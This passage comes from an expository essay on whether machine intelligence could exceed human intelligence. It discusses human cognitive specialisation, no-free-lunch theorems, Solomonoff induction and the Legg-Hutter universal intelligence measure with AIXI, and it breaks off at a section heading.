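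Moravec's paradox has exceptions. Recognising objects is an ancient ability, yet computers matched people on a well-known test of it around 2015, when they were still poor at mathematical word problems. Programmers also had far more photographs to train computers on than recordings of robots handling things, so some of the difficulty that seems to come from evolution may come from a shortage of data. Still, the paradox shows that how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

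Goldfeder and colleagues return to Carlsen as the best that human adaptation to chess has produced. They say he "is not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards, because writing a program that plays much better is no longer particularly difficult. But "objectively good" also needs a standard, and the best engines might look bad next to perfect play. The example supports the more modest claim, which is also more useful for this debate, that performance can go far beyond that of the most gifted and practised human, even at a game people have studied for centuries.

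In answer to Hassabis, whom Elon Musk had supported, the paper says that people can solve only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite. It adds that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots". That can't be the whole explanation, because we know about quite a few of our blind spots, including one the paper itself mentions: we can't echolocate, as bats and other animals can.

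Its other argument for specialisation is that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost nothing left for each. This would be decisive if skills had nothing in common, but someone who learns algebra can use it in physics, engineering and accounting without relearning it. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can also hurt, because the tasks may compete for space in the same network. Some large AI models therefore send each input to a specialised part of the network. The researchers expect a system built to fold both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist, unless it contains specialists of its own.

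They want the field to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, or SAI. An SAI system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills instead of testing it on an ever longer list of skills. In their view, SAI is achievable, consistent and possible to assess, three requirements that most definitions of AGI fail.

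Applying this definition may be harder than the paper suggests, because the result depends on which skills count and how well the system has to perform them. A program that learns to play chess badly in a minute isn't obviously better than one that takes a day to learn to play it well. The definition also covers only tasks that have "utility", which the paper deliberately leaves undefined, so it doesn't settle which tasks to include or how to weight them.

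SAI is close to what others call superintelligence, and the researchers consider it a realistic goal. LeCun argues that because humans are specialised, matching them is too low a target.

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to the one Chollet gave in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which treats intelligence as efficiency in learning. Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", which they consider a contradiction. It needn't be, because "general" can describe something broad that still has limits. A general hospital treats only humans, but the word still usefully distinguishes it from an eye clinic.

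Chollet illustrates the limits he sees in human intelligence with two route problems. When people try to draw, by eye, the shortest round trip that visits every dot in a set, they quickly find routes close to the best. When they look for the longest round trip, they do worse than someone who follows the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited dot. The two problems are almost identical mathematically. If you subtract every distance from some large number, the shortest trip by the new distances is the longest by the old ones. A program that works from a table of distances can use one method for both, but our ancestors only had reason to care about short routes.

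### People as universal machines

When Alan Turing defined a computing machine in 1936, he modelled it on a person doing sums, who reads a symbol, follows a rule, writes something down and moves on. So a patient person with enough paper can do any calculation a computer can, even without understanding it.

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that any being could understand. He compares this with number systems. A system that needs separate symbols for larger quantities eventually runs out of them, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can express every whole number. Deutsch thinks explanation has the same kind of threshold, which humans have crossed and other animals haven't. An alien or a machine might think faster or remember more, but people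 can make up for that with computers. He says the claim that it could understand things we never could, even with such help, amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

Human achievements give some support to the view that human intelligence is general. People can fly aircraft, understand quantum mechanics and study the geometry of infinite-dimensional spaces, although they did not evolve to do any of these things. Reading is a well-studied case. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned the brains of 63 adults, of whom 10 couldn't read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In those who could read, a patch of visual cortex that had not evolved for reading responded strongly to written words. It also responded slightly less to faces than in those who couldn't read, so learning to read may have taken some capacity away from the older skill of recognizing faces.

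But the argument from Turing machines doesn't establish Deutsch's conclusion. A person with a printout of a chess engine's code could in principle work out its moves by hand and beat Carlsen. If the engine examines a million positions a second, reproducing one second of its search would take the person more than 11 days without sleep, even at one position a second. The person might still have no idea why the move was good. Turing's result guarantees only that a person can follow every step of a computation, not that they will understand what it achieves.

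Deutsch could reply that the person can study the move afterwards and look for an explanation. This often works, and grandmasters have learned a lot from engines. But it may not always work, because the only complete explanation of some moves could be a search through millions of positions that can't be summarized. Such an explanation would be too long for a person to hold in mind, though nothing about it would be supernatural. A mind with a larger working memory might grasp it as easily as we grasp a three-move combination.

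### Problems that may be closed to us

Some philosophers think certain questions are beyond us no matter how much time and paper we have. In the 1970s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which we can at least make progress on, from mysteries, which our minds aren't built to understand. His usual example is a rat in a maze. It can learn to turn right at every second junction, but it will never learn to turn right at the prime-numbered junctions, because it doesn't have the concept of a prime number and can't acquire it. Chomsky argues that if humans are animals too, we should expect some questions to be beyond us in the same way.

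In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that humans can't understand how a brain produces conscious experience. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts can lead to a grasp of that property. We know about our experiences through introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and about brains through observation, which reveals more and more physical detail but no experience. McGinn thinks we could discover the connection between the two only through one of these faculties, and that neither can reveal it.

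McGinn's argument assumes that we can form new concepts only by extending what we observe or introspect. Physics is a problem for this assumption, because nobody has ever perceived a curved four-dimensional space-time, yet physicists describe it precisely. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with rats and monkeys because these animals understand neither the answers to certain questions nor the questions themselves, whereas people can state the questions they supposedly can't answer. His objection is fair for consciousness but less reassuring in general, since there may be other questions that nobody has ever thought to ask, and we could hardly give an example.

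It is very hard to test whether a problem is closed to us, because a closed problem looks the same as a merely difficult one until someone solves it. But cognitive closure does not support the ceiling claim, because McGinn holds that what is closed to one type of mind may be open to another. If he and Chomsky are right, a differently built mind could understand things no human ever will, which is what Bostrom means by quality superintelligence. If Deutsch is right that human intelligence is general, no such mind is possible, so a sceptic who doubts that machines could be superior to us in kind should prefer his view.

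### What psychologists have measured

People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, which might suggest that everyone has a single general ability in differing amounts. Psychologists call the common factor behind these correlations *g*, and it depends little on which tests they choose. In 2004 Wendy Johnson and colleagues reported on 436 adults who had taken three collections of tests, 42 tests in all. The researchers calculated *g* from each collection, and the three versions correlated at 0.99 or higher.

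This is impressive, but it concerns the differences between people, not the abilities they share. If every human brain contained the same specialised machinery for recognising faces or learning a language, that machinery would not contribute to the correlations, just as differences in running speed would not reveal that humans have two legs. Chollet makes a similar point about physical fitness. People who run well tend to jump and lift well too, so there is something like general fitness, but the human body is still adapted to life on land and would perform badly at the bottom of the sea.

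A puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1966 shows more directly how people reason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled the results of early experiments and found that only 5 of 128 people had chosen E and 7.

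People do much better when the same puzzle is about a drinking-age rule. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers checking that anyone drinking beer was over 19. The cards showed a beer, a Coke, an age of 22 and an age of 16. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly checked the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved the version with letters and numbers.

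Leda Cosmides, who developed this line of research with John Tooby, argued in 1989 that people have an evolved ability to detect cheats. To rule out familiarity as an explanation, she invented a tribe with the rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Some participants were told that cassava was a prized aphrodisiac reserved for married men, who wore the tattoo, so breaking the rule meant taking a benefit dishonestly. Others were told that the rule only described which men lived where cassava grew. About three quarters of the first group solved the problem, compared with about a fifth of the second. When Cosmides reversed the rule, so that logic required a different choice of cards, most people still picked the cards that would expose a cheat.

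Critics have proposed broader explanations. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already found in 1985 that 61% of people solved the task when it used an abstract rule about permission, with no benefit or story attached, compared with 19% when it used an arbitrary rule about cards. In 1995 Dan Sperber and colleagues got more than half of their participants to solve versions that involved neither cheating nor permission, by making it obvious that the exceptions mattered. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the tasks aren't logically the same, because Wason's participants have to find out whether a rule is true, while the police officer takes the rule for granted and looks for people who break it.

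Cosmides and Tooby have other evidence, including a 2002 study in which a patient with brain damage solved 70% of puzzles about avoiding danger but only 39% of puzzles about social exchange. This suggests that separate systems handle the two, though the study covered only one patient. However, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that language models also did better on Wason's puzzle when it involved realistic rules. Language models did not evolve to catch cheats, so a system can evidently acquire this pattern from human writing. Its presence in people therefore doesn't prove that evolution produced it directly.

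Whichever explanation is right, people don't apply the same logic to every subject, but they can learn to. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students Wason's original kind of puzzle. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of the small groups who could discuss it. Untrained individual reasoning seems fairly specialised, but people can reason much more generally with argument, teaching and notation.

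Chimpanzees might seem to be the clearest evidence that human memory is specialised as well. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported an experiment in which five numerals appeared briefly at random places on a touchscreen and then turned into white squares, which had to be touched in the order of the numerals they had replaced. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 80% right whether the numerals were visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. Nine university students did about as well at the longest duration, but fell to about 40% at 210 milliseconds, which is too short to look around the screen. Inoue and Matsuzawa suggested that young chimpanzees have something like photographic memory, which our ancestors may have lost as they acquired language.

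But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. A year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported that two students had surpassed him after practice. These samples are tiny, but they show that people can match Ayumu, so the original result is no longer good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories. Ayumu was the best of the chimpanzees tested, so nobody knows how others would do with equal practice.

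Practice can greatly improve one ability without improving a closely related one. Around 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who could at first repeat about seven random digits. After some 230 hours of training, he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner, and much of his method was turning groups of digits into running times. When the researchers switched from digits to letters, he was back to about six. Such narrow improvement is much the sort of adaptation that Goldfeder and colleagues describe.

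### Where the headroom would be

If human intelligence is a collection of abilities that evolution and practice have developed to different degrees, there is no single quantity that an engineer could increase to make a mind better at everything. Improving memory for digits might not even improve memory for letters. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubts about a single curve of intelligence, and it suggests that success at chess or mathematics is little help in predicting when machines will be able to tidy a kitchen.

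Evolution has had a long time to improve how we see, move and read one another's intentions, so the best possible performance at these may be only moderately better than ours. There should be much more room for improvement on tasks that evolution never selected for, such as finding longest routes, testing arbitrary rules or searching millions of chess positions. Much of modern science and engineering is more like these tasks than like seeing or moving.

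Hassabis's view leads to a similar expectation for a different reason. If the brain is a general learner limited by time, memory and data, then a machine with the same generality and more of all three should outperform it. Deutsch would say that we could eventually understand anything such a machine could. Even so, we might need several centuries to do what the machine could do in a week.

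## What the no-free-lunch theorem shows about general ability

LeCun's count of possible rules shows that no finite mind can learn them all. The no-free-lunch theorem, from the 1990s, seems to prove the stronger claim that no method of solving problems is better than any other. Some sceptics cite it as proof that general intelligence is impossible.

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied search, which means looking for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. An engineer might search for the wing shape with the least drag, for example. The problem is a function f that gives every option a value, and the searcher learns a value only by trying that option. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing the next option from the results so far. For a finite number of options and values, any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ satisfy

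Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂).

Here d is a sequence of m values, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a finds exactly that sequence in its first m trials on problem f. The sum runs over every possible f. So if all possible problems count equally, any two algorithms have the same average performance, however we score their results. On average, random search does as well as the cleverest method, and walking downhill is as good a way to find a mountain top as walking uphill.

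The theorem measures search effort only by the number of different options an algorithm tries. Two programs that make the same choices are rated equal even if one takes a second and the other takes a year. The theorem therefore puts no limit on what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence.

### A proof with three points

Wolpert published a similar result for learning in 1996, and a small case of it is easy to check. Suppose three points, A, B and C, are each labelled 0 or 1, which allows eight labellings. A learner sees the labels of A and B and must guess the label of C. If A and B have the same label, the repeating rule is to guess that label for C, and the contrary rule is to guess the other one. If A and B have different labels, the learner guesses 0 under either rule.

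| A and B | C | Repeating rule | Contrary rule | Weights that favour regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | 1/4 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | 1/12 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | Right | Right | 1/12 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | Right | Right | 1/12 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong | 1/12 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | 1/12 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | 1/4 |

Both rules are right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule can do better or worse. The rows come in pairs with the same labels for A and B but different labels for C. A learner sees the same thing in both rows of a pair, so it makes the same guess in both and is right in exactly one. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the chances of being right in the two rows still add up to one.

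The proof for search is similar. An algorithm's results so far determine what it tries next, so a given sequence of m values fixes the value of f at m options and leaves the others free. With three options and two trials, every algorithm therefore gets each of the four possible sequences on exactly two of the eight problems.

Now suppose the labellings are not equally likely. The last column of the table gives a quarter of the weight to each of the two labellings in which all three points agree, and divides the other half equally among the remaining six. The repeating rule is now right two thirds of the time and the contrary rule one third. If the extra weight went to 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 instead, these two rates would be reversed.

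Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says the theorems were never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely, and that the uniform average is a mathematical tool. Still, knowing only that real-world problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't tell anyone which algorithm to use, because all algorithms tie again if we average over every possible way of weighting the problems. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on.

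### The theorem as an argument against general intelligence

In his 2017 essay, quoted in the MIRI reply, Chollet used the theorem to argue that general intelligence doesn't exist. He says we know this "for a fact" because no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems, and he concludes that we can understand intelligence only in relation to a specific problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that citing the theorem to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign".

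Goldfeder and colleagues first use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that any definition of AGI covering everything computable is infeasible, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. They later cite it to explain why specialised systems should outperform general ones, since an algorithm does better than others by fitting its target problem.

The first use is fair, but few people who expect superintelligence think it would be best at every computable task. The second goes beyond the theorem, which gives specialists no advantage. Averaged over all possible problems, a protein-folding program does no better than a general one, and neither does better than chance. Specialists have an advantage only after someone chooses which problems to include, and the size of that advantage doesn't follow from the theorem.

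Chollet's conclusion has a similar problem. If equal performance across all possible problems ruled out general intelligence, it would also mean that a person has no more general ability than a pair of dice. People are plainly better than dice at nearly everything anyone wants done, so the average over all possible problems must be the wrong measure.

### Problems that people actually meet

In *No Free Lunch*, an introduction to the 1997 paper, Strauss and Balasubramanian draw an "annoying corollary" from the theorem. If an algorithm does unusually well on a set of tests, it must do worse than average across all the problems outside that set. This is true, but nearly all of those problems are as random as most of the rules LeCun counted, and nobody needs to solve them.

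AISafety.info gives the usual reply, that the theorem holds only over the entire set of possible sequences. For search, however, it also holds over some smaller sets. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, describes a sharper version from 2001, which shows that all algorithms perform equally well over any set of problems that is closed under permutation. A set is closed in this way if shuffling any problem's values among the options always produces another problem in the set. On any other set, some algorithms can do better than others.

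McDermott shows that real problems can fail this condition, using the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In his example with six cities, the shortest trip has length 6 and the longest has length 32. Swapping two neighbouring cities in the shortest trip can be done in six ways, each giving a trip of length 8. Suppose the shortest and longest trips exchanged lengths, while all other trips kept theirs. The trip that was shortest would now have length 32. Each road in it also appears in four of the six variants, so the variants would need a total length of at least 4 × 32 = 128. But they total only 6 × 8 = 48, so no map could produce these lengths. The shuffled problem is therefore not a travelling salesman problem, and the theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that beats random search on every travelling salesman problem.

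McDermott also rejects the common advice that each field needs a specially designed algorithm. Researchers have kept the general methods that worked and dropped the others, so those that remain may already fit most of the problems people care about. A single method could in principle do better than chance in engineering, planning and vehicle routing, and do worse than chance only on problems nobody wants to solve.

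However, even a simple problem can defeat a search algorithm. Suppose an uphill search works well on some landscape, and someone swaps the heights of its highest and lowest points. The new landscape is almost as easy to describe as the old one, but now a downhill search finds the peak. McDermott thinks we seldom meet such traps in practice, but they confirm Wolpert's point that an algorithm needs the right kind of regularity.

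An example from Wolpert shows how much regularity everyone assumes. Scientists often choose between methods by picking the one that does best on data they have held back, a procedure called cross-validation. They could instead pick the one that does worst. Averaged over all possible problems, this would work just as well, yet Wolpert finds it hard to imagine any scientist preferring it.

The sceptics' evolutionary argument explains human intelligence as an adaptation, so it also assumes that our world has regularities a brain can exploit. If every problem were equally likely, past experience would be no guide to the future, and an organ that used a fifth of an animal's resting energy to learn from experience would be a waste.

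### From a fixed guess to Solomonoff induction

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky uses coin flips to explain how one way of learning can be more general than another. The simplest forecaster always gives heads a probability of 73%. It does perfectly if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but if that number is wrong, it can't learn this from the flips.

Laplace's rule of succession starts from the assumption that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

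(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any flips this is 1/2. After four heads and no tails it is 5/6, so tails still has a probability of 1/6.

We can calculate how much accuracy Laplace's rule loses by being more general. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) points, where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurs. The penalty for a 50% forecast is always one point, while the penalty for a confident mistake is much larger. The table shows the average penalty over 1,000 flips of three coins.

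| Forecaster | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always 73% heads | 1,172 | 841 | 1,789 |
| Laplace's rule | 1,004 | 846 | 371 |

On the coin it was designed for, the specialist beats Laplace's rule by only about half a per cent. On the other two coins, it does worse than someone who ignores the flips. Laplace's rule loses slightly to the constant 50% forecast when the coin is fair, so its lunch isn't free, but Yudkowsky calls it "not all that expensive". This result doesn't carry over to every skill, but it shows that a generalist can do nearly as well as a specialist at the specialist's own task.

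People can recognise patterns that Laplace's rule misses. Take the sequence HTTHTTHTTHTT, where H is heads and T is tails. It contains four heads and eight tails, so Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/14, or about 36%, on the next flip. A person sees that each head is followed by two tails and is nearly certain that the next flip will be heads. (The fixed 73% forecast happens to beat Laplace's rule on this flip, but does badly on the two tails that should follow.)

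Solomonoff induction is more general still. It considers every computer program that could have produced the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the starting weight for each extra bit of length. As flips come in, programs that predicted wrongly drop out, and the rest determine the next forecast. This method can eventually learn any sequence that a short program can generate, including many that look random to people, such as the binary digits of the square root of 7. No real computer can carry it out exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an output.

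Yudkowsky concludes that human intelligence can be very general in practice without being completely general. People could work on the Moon because induction still works there. An electron, for example, has the same charge as it does on Earth. Any person or machine would be helpless in a universe where measurements were unrelated to earlier ones. In our universe, Solomonoff induction could find far more patterns than people can, but nobody can run it, so it doesn't show how many of those patterns a real machine could find.

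### How regular real data are

How useful general learning is depends on how much regularity real problems share. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, measure this regularity using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Real data can usually be compressed a great deal, while random data almost never can. The researchers were able to compress the labels of most of the data sets they tried by using trained neural networks.

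In one experiment, they tested whether a convolutional network, a design that engineers developed for photographs, could learn from tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column, and trained the network to predict the labels. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about pictures did not help. It still predicted well, and the researchers attribute nearly all of its success to a general preference for simple solutions.

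They also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on number sequences that come from short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on as i counts up from zero. The probability that the model produced a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random settings were more likely to produce repetitive sequences than complicated ones.

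Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building real models. Their evidence may make the world look more regular than it is, because people tend to collect and publish data sets in which they expect to find a pattern. But this bias matters less to whether a machine could outperform people, because people can't learn from patternless data either.

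The researchers don't claim that today's networks are fully general. Transformers, the design behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input, so they can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well.

### Hoel's wider principle

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel accepts that the theorem can't settle the matter, because it ignores how likely each problem is. In "Superintelligence is a free lunch", a 2017 essay on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he proposes a broader no-free-lunch principle for evolution, learning and engineering. The replies so far don't address this principle.

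He contrasts two views of intelligence. The first, which he calls deistic, is that intelligence is a single scale with rocks at one end and a godlike AI at the other. The second is the evolutionary view, which he prefers, that an intelligence is an adaptation to a small part of the space of possible problems.

Hoel asks us to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive more hardship than a tardigrade, reproduce faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel says we can define such an organism, but it couldn't exist. A mutation that helps in one environment will often, "perhaps always", do harm in others, which is why evolution keeps producing new forms and never arrives at a final one.

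He thinks the same is true of minds. No single brain or network plays perfect Go and also moves with agility, tells a funny story, bluffs at poker, factors enormous numbers and plans world domination. He concludes that we can define a superintelligence but not build one. Even a system that did fairly well at everything would lose to specialists that gave up some abilities to improve others. As evidence, he cites work by the AI researcher Julian Togelius, in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games.

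In a later note, Hoel concedes that a single AI system can now do very well at many tasks without the switching between separate modules that he had described. He now expects AI to match humans in general ability within his lifetime, though he still considers true superintelligence impossible. His concession weakens the argument from specialists, because the game-playing programs turned out to be poor evidence of what one system could do.

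### Where the trade-offs begin

A superintelligence, as most people use the word, only has to beat humans at cognitive tasks, whereas the superorganism has to beat every species at its own speciality. A system that played Go imperfectly and factored numbers more slowly than a dedicated program could still be far better than people at both.

Biology also has successful generalists. Humans are slower than antelopes and weaker than gorillas, but they live on every continent. In 2018, Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated that humans outweigh all wild mammals combined by more than eight to one. Not every genetic change involves a trade-off. Reversing a mutation that damages the nervous system, for example, makes an animal better off almost everywhere.

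A commenter on Hoel's essay suggests that humans could be far from the boundary at which any gain in one ability requires a loss in another. Suppose a system has 100 units of some resource to divide between two skills, and its score in each equals the units it puts into that skill. No system can score 100 in both, and one that scores 50 in each will lose to a specialist in either. But if a person scores 20 in one and 30 in the other, that system will beat them at both.

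A machine can also get around some of these trade-offs by storing many specialised programs and running the one it needs. Choosing the right program takes little data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that someone could pick the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. The chosen model's error rate on new examples of the same kind would have a more than 99% chance of being within 3.4 percentage points of its test result. Storing the programs and running the tests would still use resources, so this approach reduces the trade-offs but doesn't eliminate them.

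Hoel, Chollet, and Goldfeder and colleagues are therefore right that any system with limited resources faces trade-offs and none can be the best at everything. But the ceiling claim requires these trade-offs to begin near the human level. The theorem can't show that they do, because its proof would be the same if people were half or ten times as intelligent as they are.

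## The highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence

The no-free-lunch theorem says that all methods perform equally well on average when all possible problems count equally. If simpler problems count for more, some agents do better on average than others. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a measure of this kind and specifies the agent that would get the highest possible score.

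Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale, which IQ is not. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

### Adding up performance across environments

In their framework, an agent chooses an action on each turn, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent earns a reward for correctly guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess or an exam would also fit, with rewards for winning or for correct answers.

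The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. The sum runs over E, the set of all environments μ that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. E includes environments that involve chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of its shortest description as a program. The weights 2^(−K(μ)) favour simple environments in the same way as Solomonoff induction, and they add up to at most 1.

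Legg and Hutter couldn't give infinitely many environments equal weight, and they gave simpler ones more weight because intelligent people also prefer simple explanations. Nearly everyone who is asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 as k goes from 1 to 4, but it gives 58 next.

Suppose there were only three environments, with invented complexities much lower than real ones. The first rewards the agent for alternating between two buttons, the second for climbing a playground slide and sliding down, and the third for winning at chess.

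| Environment | Complexity in bits | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Slide | 4 | 1/16 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.163 | 0.032 |

The generalist's score is 0.9/8 + 0.8/16 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.163. The specialist's perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to its score. Legg and Hutter likewise rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple learner that records which action has earned the best rewards after each observation and usually repeats it.

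### The agent with the highest score

AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined a few years earlier, gets the maximum score. It extends Solomonoff induction from predicting sequences to choosing actions. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments it could be in, each with a starting weight of 2^(−K).

After each observation, AIXI uses Bayes' rule to multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to that observation. A hypothesis that is ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. If the longer hypothesis predicts ten observations with certainty, while the rival assigns each a 50% chance, the two end up equally likely.

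AIXI then plans by working out all the possible futures for every action, weighting them by its current beliefs, and picking the action with the highest expected total reward. The slide shows why it has to look ahead. In Legg and Hutter's version, resting at the bottom earns 1/32 on the first turn and 1/64 on the second. Climbing earns nothing on the first turn, but sliding down earns 1/4 on the second. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will stay at the bottom. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI doesn't need a separate instruction to explore, because learning about the environment often leads to more reward later.

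AIXI has the highest score because its starting beliefs give each environment the same weight as the formula does. Its expected reward therefore equals its universal intelligence, and it always acts to maximize this. No agent can do better on average, but many can do better in particular environments. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. In one environment, with a weight of 1/8, the left door leads to a reward of 1 and the right door to nothing. In another, with a weight of 1/16, the rewards are swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it chooses, so the best it can do is go left and score 1/8 out of a possible 3/16.

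As with Solomonoff induction, no computer can run AIXI exactly, because there is no general way to find K. Even if K were known, planning would require far too much computation. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses on each turn, AIXI would have to consider 10^40 futures to look 20 turns ahead.

But Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that computable agents can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In their version of the measure, rewards in the distant future hardly count, so an agent that takes AIXI's early actions from a stored table would lose very little, whatever it did afterwards. Nobody knows how to fill in such a table, which would also be enormous, so the result doesn't show how close a real machine could get.

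AIXI also can't correctly model another agent as capable as itself. Because it isn't computable, it doesn't belong to the set of environments it considers. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, if an environment contains a second AIXI, the first has no correct hypothesis about that environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a variant called reflective AIXI. It is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

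### Whether people are near the ceiling

Hutter later considered what this ceiling would mean for an intelligence explosion. At face value it rules one out, because no score can exceed AIXI's. He expects that competing agents with more and more computing power would approach AIXI, much as chess programs approach perfect play, without ever reaching it. (He thinks there may be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.)

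Speed alone doesn't raise the score, because the environment waits for the agent's next action. Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

More computing power therefore helps only if the agent uses it to choose better actions. Hutter notes that on realistic learning problems, many algorithms stop improving before they reach the best possible performance, however much computing power they have. Two agents with the highest possible score could still differ in speed, and the faster one would have a large advantage in the real world, where rivals don't wait.

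Hutter doubts that humans are already close to the highest possible score, but he "cannot rule it out". He points out that behaviour people once called irrational often makes sense once we know its goal, so we may be better at achieving our goals than we think. Still, he knows of no good argument that humans should be near the top even of the range possible for biological minds.

Legg and Hutter are also unsure. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments. But because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses, they suggest that people might not do very well in unfamiliar complex environments compared with some machine-learning algorithms, though they say this is difficult to know without experiments.

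### How many times a person's score is possible

No agent can score more than 1, so any system's score can only be a limited multiple of a human's. If a person scores h, the largest possible multiple is the maximum score divided by h, which is less than 1/h.

| Human score | Highest possible multiple of it | Most times it could double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | Less than 10 | 3 |
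| 0.001 | Less than 1,000 | 9 |
| 0.000001 | Less than 1,000,000 | 19 |

Exponential growth on this measure would therefore have to stop eventually. But nobody knows the human score, so growth could stop before the first doubling above the human level or after the nineteenth.

The multiple also depends on where the scale puts its zero. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores 1/2. A person who does better than chance then scores more than 1/2, so no agent can score twice as high as that person. But a score of zero doesn't mean an absence of intelligence, because to score very low, an agent has to avoid rewards systematically, which Leike and Hutter point out is just as hard as collecting them.

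Suppose that on this scale random behaviour scores 0.5, a person scores 0.501 and AIXI scores 0.9. AIXI's score is about 1.8 times the person's, but its lead over random behaviour is 400 times the person's. So "a thousand times smarter" has no single meaning, even on a formal measure with a known maximum.

### How the result depends on the reference machine

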